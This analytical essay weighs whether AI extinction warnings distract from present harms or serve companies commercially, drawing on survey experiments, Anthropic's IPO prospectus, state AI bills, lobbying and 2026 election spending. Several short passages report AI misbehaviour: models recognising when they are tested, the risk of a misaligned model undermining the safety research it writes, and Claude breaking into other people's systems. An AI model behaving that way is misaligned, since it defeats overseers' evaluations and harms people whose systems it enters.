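Another common criticism is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing, such as discrimination, fraud and fake pornography. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to it, observes that the question of extinction had by then reached the White House and Downing Street. Officials there have limited attention, so it matters which issues they focus on.

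Hoes and Gilardi tested whether the distraction occurs among ordinary people. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, publicly registering their hypotheses and methods beforehand. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like The New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

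The headlines about extinction had these effects:

| Rating | First test | June 2024 test |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

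"Not significant" here means the result could easily be chance once the researchers allow for having tested many hypotheses. Only the −0.42 result supports the distraction theory, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests the true effect in that experiment was between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible, but a large one looks unlikely. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

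These experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. Years of coverage might have a different effect, and people can remain concerned about discrimination while hearing less about it. Critics are also usually concerned that warnings of catastrophe distract institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's findings weigh against the idea that the warnings simply distract individuals, but do not settle how they affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

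In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to see whether warnings of extinction move people to act. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the danger to their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern. This counts somewhat against the view that talk of extinction dominates the public's attention, though the study came before the accidents of 2026.

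The critics' best evidence about institutions concerns money and access. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) note in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research. Open Philanthropy also paid for a fellow in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. These facts show influence, but to show distraction, critics would also need to know how the money and the senator's time would otherwise have been spent. For example, a $10 million gift to alignment research takes money from a group that studies discrimination only if that group would otherwise have received it.

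Loi and colleagues also object to the arithmetic behind the focus on extinction. They argue that if one counts every future generation, even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people alive today, and that the chance is only a guess. They are right that nobody can measure it, but the case for focusing on extinction doesn't depend on future generations. A 1% chance of killing everyone now alive would amount to about 80 million expected deaths.

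They also argue that this focus is convenient for companies, because their profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it kills everyone. *AGI Hype*, an online essay, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing four cases, in which lawmakers write rules for either AGI or existing AI, and AGI either arrives or doesn't. Companies do best if lawmakers prepare for AGI and it never arrives, because the products companies already sell then face few rules.

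Both arguments overlook the revenue companies could lose by taking precautions. A lab that has to delay a model for six months loses revenue whether or not the model is dangerous, and Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed a 2024 California bill aimed at catastrophic harm. Lawmakers can also address present and catastrophic risks together, since the European Union's AI Act contains rules for recruitment software as well as for the most capable models. A commenter on *AGI Hype* asked whether its author would support the same policies if AGI were close. The author replied that governments should spread their efforts across near and distant risks, using evidence from the whole field rather than relying on the companies' claims. Few people who worry about extinction would object to that approach.

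### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus is a useful test of the advertising theory because its purpose was to sell shares. Its discussion of risks took up 69,800 of about 240,000 words and included a warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

US law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe what could go wrong. CNA's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* explains that these disclosures also help protect the company from later lawsuits, and don't mean that it expects each of these things to happen. A buyer who loses money may be able to sue over an important fact that the prospectus left out, but will find it much harder to sue over a danger it described. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies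 new listings, says that long lists of risks are common.

The warning about humanity is therefore weak evidence of sincerity and equally weak evidence of salesmanship, because a company whose leaders had talked about extinction for years could hardly leave the subject out.

Anthropic gave 93 of 335 pages to risks, or about 28%, while SpaceX, which listed five months earlier, gave 38 of 277, or about 14%, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* and Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic also went beyond ordinary legal caution by warning investors that its product might lead to human extinction, which few companies, if any, had ever done.

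SpaceX's filing was much more pessimistic about data centres in space than Musk, its founder, who had called them "a no-brainer". The company told investors that they relied on unproven technology and might never make commercial sense, according to CNA's *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*. Anthropic's filing, by contrast, was far less alarming than Amodei's own estimate. It said that AI "could" pose a risk of destroying humanity, while Amodei has put the chance at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

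Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as routine. In his view, the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and it played the danger down "quite a lot". If frightening people were a good way to sell shares, one would expect to see it most in a prospectus.

A company's admission that AI could cause human extinction also deters investors less than it may seem to. If AI killed everyone, Anthropic shareholders would be no worse off than people who owned government bonds. A selfish investor choosing between the two can therefore ignore that possibility, but not a warning that large customers may leave.

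More specific admissions are better evidence of candour. Anthropic told investors that its models may recognise when they are being tested, which limits its ability to judge whether they are safe. It said the models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a badly aligned model could undermine that work. It also warned that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. None of these admissions makes Claude more attractive to customers. Anthropic did not tell investors how much it spends on safety, but it said separately that safety work took about 6% of the computing power used for its AI research in a sample week in July.

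*Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Bhaskar Chakravorti, 2026) makes a different complaint, that Anthropic describes harm to the public only as a risk to Anthropic itself. SpaceX did the same when it told investors that it might lose access to certain markets because of allegations that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of women and children without consent.

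Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, keeps a register of 103 risks from AI, many of which have already hurt people. He found that Anthropic mentions people's overreliance on AI only once in its prospectus and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. He proposes that it also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about harms to people other than investors. His examples include a Dutch person whom a fraud-detection program wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who had to label disturbing material. These cases didn't involve Claude, so they are better evidence about the industry than about Anthropic. Still, a prospectus is written for investors, and nobody should expect it to serve as a public safety report.

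### When a reputation for safety helps a company race

Some critics think Anthropic's warnings sell the company rather than the technology. Customers, employees and lawmakers may trust a lab more if it seems worried, and may then forgive it for building the technology it warns about. Anthropic has argued since its early days that it can lead on safety only if it builds advanced models itself, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described in 2023.

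Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues in *Anthropic delenda est* that Anthropic is worse than its rivals because it protects the whole AI race by persuading people who care about safety to spare it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at AI Now, says Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. According to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she thinks the company has always paid too much attention to distant catastrophes and too little to harm from existing chatbots. Elmore and Khlaaf would disagree about which dangers matter most, but both think Anthropic's reputation for safety is undeserved.

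On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published the short "MisAnthropic" statement, which includes the line "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signers say the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. ABC Color's *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura* (2026) reports the accusation that Anthropic uses an image of safety to attract investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its commitments. The signers also accuse the company of lobbying for rules that suit it.

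The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, the physicist Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) also lists Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of developing AI faster. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The first accusation is largely accurate. In its prospectus, Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that Claude made more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic also gave up its promise to pause, but saying it did so "quietly" seems unfair, because it published its reasons.

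Critics can have commercial interests too. Igor Babuschkin, one of the signers, co-founded xAI. Thomas Wolf, another signer, co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes downloadable models that compete with Claude. These interests don't make the accusations false, any more than Amodei's shares make his warnings false.

The Center for AI Safety's history is harder to reconcile with the idea that warnings are advertising. In 2023 it organised the best-known statement about extinction from AI, which Altman and Amodei signed. Three years later it tried to damage Anthropic's reputation just as the company was selling shares. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, urged investors to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The appeal seems to have made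 little difference to investors, since the shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. Amodei had answered similar criticism in November 2025, when an interviewer raised the charge of "safety theatre". He said that people could already check some of the company's claims, while the rest would depend on the future (Delo.ua, *CEO Anthropic розкрив ризики ШІ та підходи до безпечного використання моделей*). In his October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, he listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money. Besides the decisions already described, Mowshowitz mentions very strict filters on biology questions and Anthropic's contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

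These decisions are better evidence that Anthropic's concern is sincere than that the company is safe. A company can be more careful than its rivals and still not careful enough, as Anthropic's grades in the *AI Safety Index* suggest. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, argues that a company can't convincingly present itself as safe while it weakens its earlier commitments. That is a judgement about Anthropic's conduct and isn't based on tests of its models.

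### Companies that gain by playing danger down

The advertising theory also has to explain why so many companies with large investments in AI have preferred to reassure people. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving, or arriving fast.

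Reassurance can also be profitable. A company that persuades lawmakers that its products are harmless may avoid expensive rules, and companies that sell chips would lose orders if labs slowed down. Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 partly to get him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg didn't want policymakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by rushing into AI. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's warnings because he owns shares should be equally sceptical of such reassurances. Executives can also change their position, and ABC Color lists Zuckerberg among those who called for a slowdown in September 2026.

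A company may gain most by warning about AI in general while reassuring people about its own products. Warning about some future AI hurts a company much less than admitting that the model it sells today is badly aligned. One of Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic concerns a letter it sent to Congress after Claude had broken into other people's systems. The company blamed the incidents on a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, though it later took back part of the letter.

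## Whether companies seek regulation to keep rivals out

Critics often suspect that warnings of catastrophe are meant to frighten lawmakers into passing rules that large AI companies can easily afford and small ones can't, which would leave the large companies with less competition. Such rules have benefited large companies in other industries. AI companies have taken sides on several bills and must disclose some of their political spending, so this suspicion is easier to check than most claims about their motives.

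### Stigler's theory

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek regulation and benefit from it. A company might want the government to give it money, keep out new competitors, weaken substitute products or fix prices. Stigler thought that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. He used American limits on oil imports to explain why companies may prefer such control to cash. The limits cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, while a subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the refiners. But a subsidy would have attracted new refiners, who would have claimed a share of it.

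One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not admitted a new major airline since its creation in 1938. He also pointed to truck weight limits, which in the early 1930s tended to be stricter in states where railway journeys were short and trucks competed most with trains. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and could therefore replace the train.

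*George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, by Carrigan and Coglianese, points out that Stigler's paper never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though people now associate him with it. An article in ProMarket argues that he overclaimed by saying that regulation benefits industry as a general rule. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that even useful regulation can reduce competition, a view that Conversable Economist (2022) attributes to the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can pay for safety trials more easily than small ones can, and the banking rules that Congress passed in 2010 led many small banks to close or sell up.

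Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $5 million a year on tests, audits and lawyers. A lab with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million spends 25% and may not survive. If start-ups would otherwise have taken $30 million a year of the lab's profit, the law leaves the lab $25 million a year better off after its own $5 million in compliance costs.

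Now suppose the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. The start-up pays nothing, and if it grows past the threshold, the law will cost it at most 1% of revenue. The lab still pays $5 million but gets almost no protection from competitors. Whom a bill covers, and whether large companies supported or resisted its exemptions, are therefore important evidence of whether those companies want regulation to keep rivals out.

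### From the Senate hearings to the "cartel"

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the development of the most powerful AI models. Gary Marcus, who testified beside him, warned that such rules might do little except keep out small companies. Altman said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the other leaders, and that he didn't want to slow start-ups or open-source projects. Two months later Dario Amodei told senators that people could misuse AI on a large scale in biology and other fields, and recommended a "testing and auditing regime", according to The American Conservative.

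The investor Marc Andreessen made the charge in an essay that June. He borrowed the economists' story of Baptists and bootleggers, who both supported bans on alcohol, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because they sold it illegally. Andreessen cast sincere AI safety campaigners as the Baptists, and chief executives who wanted a government-protected cartel as the bootleggers. He had a financial interest too, since his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in many AI start-ups.

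The same month, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the European Union's AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. This made OpenAI look insincere, but the documents behind the report showed it trying to avoid a regulatory burden, not impose one on its rivals. In May 2025, Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before a company could release a model would be "disastrous".

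Anthropic then became the main target. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, accused its co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The technology journalist Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the accusation convenient for Anthropic's competitors and for officials who want faster development, and thought that Clark and Amodei were sincere. In response to the accusation, Amodei said that Anthropic had supported, and helped to propose, an exemption for smaller companies in the California law it had just endorsed.

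Even a sincere company can profit from a bad law, so sincerity doesn't settle the matter. When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Sacks told the labs to stop pretending they needed a break from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". The American Conservative compared the plan with one that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed during the Great Depression. Swope wanted trade associations that could keep prices high, and his plan covered only firms with at least 50 employees. The magazine also recalled that railway cartels had lobbied for laws requiring every railway to publish its prices, so that none could secretly undercut the others. It described embedded evaluators as a similar way to catch companies that break from the group.

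The comparison has some merit, since a slowdown would restrict output and the labs would need a way to detect cheating. The American Conservative adds that slowing down would let unprofitable labs cut their spending without fearing a more aggressive rival. Anthropic would benefit less than this suggests, because it can't cancel most of its $895 billion in commitments.

Erick Erickson argues in a Townhall column that Amodei asks for audits because they are a fixed cost that large companies absorb easily, and that Amodei never mentions legal liability, which grows with the harm a product does. (Erickson says Claude wrote most of the column.) This distinction is a good way to tell rules that protect large companies from rules that burden them, but Anthropic's record is better than Erickson suggests. In 2024 it asked California to rely more on liability for actual harm and less on enforcement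 before harm occurs. In November 2026 Amodei said that complying with his proposed law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits.

### Whom the bills covered

The main American bills all distinguished frontier labs from everyone else. Several set the threshold at a training run of more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations.

| Proposal | Whom it covered | Small companies | Outcome |
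|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and of large modifications costing above $10 million | Exempt unless they trained or modified such a model | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly developers that train with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million | Lighter duties if they trained a model that large, otherwise exempt | In force since January 2026 |
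| New York's RAISE Act | At first, developers that spent over $100 million on training the largest models; after amendment, a revenue line like California's | Largely exempt | The governor signed it in December 2025; it takes effect in 2027 |
| Federal ban on state AI laws | Would have blocked most state rules for AI for ten years | No separate treatment | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 |
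| Anthropic's federal proposal, 2026 | Models above a compute threshold | Exempt unless they trained such a model | Not law |

SB 1047 was the strictest of the state bills. It would have required developers to write and follow safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. SB 53 and RAISE mainly require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

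None of these rules would have applied to a start-up that spent $20 million training a model. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, arguing that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

The exemptions don't fully resolve the critics' objection. Many start-ups build on models that Meta and others let anyone download, and Meta warned that SB 1047 would discourage it from releasing them. Developers can't recall a downloadable model or control what others do with it, so rules about shutdown or misuse are harder for them to follow. Stigler had also noticed that regulators often favour small firms. Under the oil import limits, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, compared with 3.8% for the largest. An exemption may therefore be a concession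 that large companies make to get a law passed, but a generous enough exemption would remove most of their protection from competition.

### Where the companies stood

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE | Overriding state laws, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautiously favourable after amendments | Endorsed | Supported the final version | Opposed the ten-year ban |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked to comply through federal or European rules instead | Supported the final version, but wanted a federal law | Asked for relief from state laws |
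| Google | Opposed | Little public comment | Little public comment | In favour |
| Meta | Opposed | Lobbied against, then called it a positive step | Opposed through an industry alliance | In favour |
| Microsoft | Little public comment | Little public comment | Little public comment | In favour |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Critical | Opposed | In favour |

Some of these positions are known from news reports. TechCrunch reported that Meta and OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, and the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon pressed for the ten-year ban. Trade groups often lobby for several companies, so a company that said little in public wasn't necessarily neutral.

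SB 1047 is the clearest test of whether the largest companies wanted regulation to keep rivals out. Google and Meta could have paid for its safety plans and audits more easily than almost anyone, but they opposed it, as did OpenAI. A company worried only about start-ups should have welcomed the bill, or at least tried to lower its thresholds. Andreessen Horowitz said it was defending start-ups, and it raised a similar objection to SB 53 even though that law mostly exempts them. After Newsom signed SB 53, the firm's head of government affairs praised its provisions for start-ups but said that regulating how companies develop AI might still squeeze them out.

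Anthropic helped to weaken SB 1047 before concluding that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says he had mixed feelings because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and a detailed law might have required much useless work. Anthropic preferred transparency rules at that stage, and says it helped to pass SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. It had also criticised RAISE in 2025, and Clark's worry then that large fines for minor violations could hurt smaller companies is evidence against the idea that Anthropic wanted regulation to keep small rivals out.

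Anthropic already published most of what transparency laws require, so they add little to its burden. Its June 2026 proposal would go much further, requiring an outside body to test every model above the compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that could accelerate the other three. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model that fails. Private testers could do the testing if the government authorised and inspected them.

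This would give the government power over Anthropic's own products, despite their bitter dispute. It could also slow down a new lab trying to catch up. Amodei's essay bases the threshold on compute rather than revenue, so a young company with a very large model would need approval even if it had few customers. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will be able to cross a fixed threshold, so Congress would need to raise it periodically to keep small developers exempt.

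The other companies have mostly supported voluntary rules or a single national standard. Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the White House Accord, which has no penalties, but Microsoft did not. Altman and Brockman's proposal in November relied on agreement among labs. Leading the Future, an election group with money from Andreessen Horowitz's founders, wants light federal rules to replace stricter state laws. Its strategist Zac Moffatt told Fox News that it backs candidates who understand the need for a "national regulatory framework on AI". The most ambitious idea came from outside the industry, in a bill to create a cabinet-level agency for AI that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced days after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic.

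### What they spend on lobbying

Companies must report to Congress every quarter what they spend on lobbying the federal government. Tech Oversight (2026) and Issue One (2026), two groups critical of the industry, give figures from these filings that add up to the following totals:

| Company | Federal lobbying, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | about $13.1 million |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | about $9.4 million |
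| Microsoft | about $5.6 million |
| Anthropic | about $3.6 million |
| Nvidia | about $2.6 million |
| OpenAI | about $2.2 million |

Anthropic spent more on lobbying in those six months than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic reported another $2.11 million and OpenAI reported $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

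These totals are only a rough guide to lobbying on AI, because they cover every subject. Meta, for example, also lobbies on children's safety and privacy. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* tried to isolate AI and found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Microsoft, Meta and Google were the biggest spenders.

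The filings list the topics each company raised but not the positions it took. Infobae reports that Anthropic lobbied on children's online safety, a bill to make data-centre companies pay electricity costs that now fall on households, and export controls in a bill called the AI Overwatch Act. OpenAI discussed cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. The companies that have most often resisted binding rules also have the largest lobbying budgets, but POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) notes that some companies favour more oversight. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, therefore overstates the case when he says in the same piece that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

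The accusation that Anthropic seeks regulation to keep rivals out seems strongest for export controls. Anthropic has campaigned to keep advanced chips out of China, where several companies offer cheaper, downloadable rivals to Claude. Unlike a testing law, the controls cost Anthropic almost nothing. Amodei argues that they protect democracies from authoritarian governments with very powerful AI, and he might support them even if Anthropic had no Chinese competitors. Anthropic has also given up revenue by refusing to sell to businesses based in China, but the controls would still help its business whatever Amodei's reasons are.

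### What they spent on the 2026 elections

In the United States, a super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It must disclose its donors to the Federal Election Commission. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI in 2026, and Meta funded other super PACs.

Leading the Future began in August 2025. It raised $50.3 million that year, according to NOTUS, almost all of it in gifts of $12.5 million each from Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Brockman's wife, Anna. The official filing by Leading the Future (2026) shows another $25 million in the first three months of 2026, from Andreessen and Horowitz. The filings don't cover Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit listed by Molly White's newsletter, Citation Needed. It campaigns against stricter rules and doesn't have to name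 its donors.

Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the network's nonprofit arm $20 million twice. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections, though Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network's super PACs. The restriction may matter less than it sounds, because if Anthropic pays for a group's policy advertising, other donors' money can go to elections.

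Meta gave $65 million to four committees focused on state politics. They backed candidates from both parties, particularly in states considering AI laws or a halt to new data centres. The committees had returned $25 million of the money by August, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026). Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and didn't explain them.

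The largest contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June, in which Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Other politicians might conclude from his defeat that writing an AI law is risky, but Leading the Future didn't get a winner who opposed regulation. Brockman also cancelled a further $25 million gift to the group after OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

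Both networks then spent much less on candidates in competitive races. Sledge calculated in late October that they had put $50.7 million into primaries, and that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The results in November were as follows:

| Network | Spending on the 2026 elections | Candidates for Congress elected |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |
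| Public First | more than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 |

White's tracker gives a lower combined total of $79 million for AI super PACs, but it covers only House and Senate races. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. In its most expensive competitive race of the autumn, its affiliates spent more than $4 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, and she lost. Democrats did well across the country, so AI money may have had little to do with the result.

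Public First's biggest successes were the elections to the House of two people who had written state AI laws, Scott Wiener (SB 1047 and SB 53) and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Public First spent $600,000 against Rutinel's opponent. Neither network could be sure that a candidate would support its position later. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida but came out in favour of state AI regulation. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that politicians would now fear these voters more than the industry's money.

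### What Anthropic's positions have cost it

Anthropic has been in open conflict with the US government, whereas a company that hopes to control its regulator usually tries to stay on good terms with the government. In February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude because Anthropic, which objected to mass surveillance of Americans and to fully autonomous weapons, wouldn't let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. The Department of War also declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label the US normally reserves for companies with ties to hostile countries.

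Anthropic sued, and according to Nolan, a federal court largely agreed in August that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the supply-chain label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company told investors that the fight could do "significant reputational harm" even if it won, and that some customers might delay purchases, stop using Claude or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Nolan also lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in the prospectus.

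The dispute probably hasn't cost Anthropic much business so far, since its sales have grown quickly. It is an imperfect test of the capture theory, because it was about military contracts, not safety laws. But Sacks and others in the administration had been attacking Anthropic's support for regulation since 2025, and the company kept asking for stricter rules. If this was a strategy to win the government's favour, it had worked badly by autumn 2026. It may work better with the new Democratic majority in the House, because several of its members want to regulate the industry, though some of them would like to restrain Anthropic as well.

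### Which explanation fits best

If AI companies mainly wanted to keep rivals out, the largest should have supported costly rules, resisted exemptions for small firms and tried to restrict cheaper competitors. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal and Anthropic's campaign for export controls fit this pattern. The request for an antitrust waiver might too, if the labs used the waiver to agree on more than safety. But the state bills mostly exempted small companies, and the large companies that could most easily have afforded to comply with SB 1047 fought it. The theory therefore explains a few policies better than it explains the industry's behaviour as a whole.

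A company might also want common rules because caution is expensive when its rivals don't share it. Suppose a set of safety tests costs a lab $50 million and delays its new model by two months, during which it loses $500 million in sales to faster competitors. If the law makes every lab run the same tests, customers can't get a new model sooner elsewhere, and each lab loses little more than the $50 million. In this case, a careful company should support rules that bind its strongest rivals, even if they also limit its own freedom, and it shouldn't mind if small companies are exempt. In Armstrong's and Gan's models, common limits can also make a race safer.

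Anthropic's record fits this fairly well. It supported the exemption in SB 53 and now wants the government to be able to block its own models. It gave up its promise to pause alone because of rivals with weak safeguards, which is the problem common rules are meant to solve. But a rule that Anthropic already follows burdens its competitors more than it burdens Anthropic, so the company often has both safety and commercial reasons to support the same law. Earle quotes James Andrew Lewis, a researcher and former diplomat, as saying, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". Anthropic would give stronger evidence of good faith by supporting a rule that hurt it more than it hurt OpenAI or Google.

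For the industry as a whole, the best explanation is that most companies and investors don't want strict, binding rules. They opposed SB 1047, tried to stop states from regulating AI and preferred a voluntary accord. Leading the Future disclosed $75 million in donations up to March 2026, and Meta's committees kept $40 million. Together, that is nearly three times the $41 million from Anthropic and Amodei. This comparison leaves out Public First's other donors, whose money helped it outspend Leading the Future, and most of what technology billionaires gave to candidates and parties for other reasons. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the elections.

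This explanation doesn't rule out regulatory capture. A weak federal law that overrides stronger state laws could greatly benefit the industry, and would fit Stigler's idea of regulation designed to benefit the companies it covers. Small and large companies would both gain from such a law, so focusing on harm to start-ups would miss the main danger.

Opponents of strict rules may also need less money than supporters. A bill has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a presidential veto. Leading the Future's spokesman noted after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. If all 100 senators vote, 41 can block a bill.
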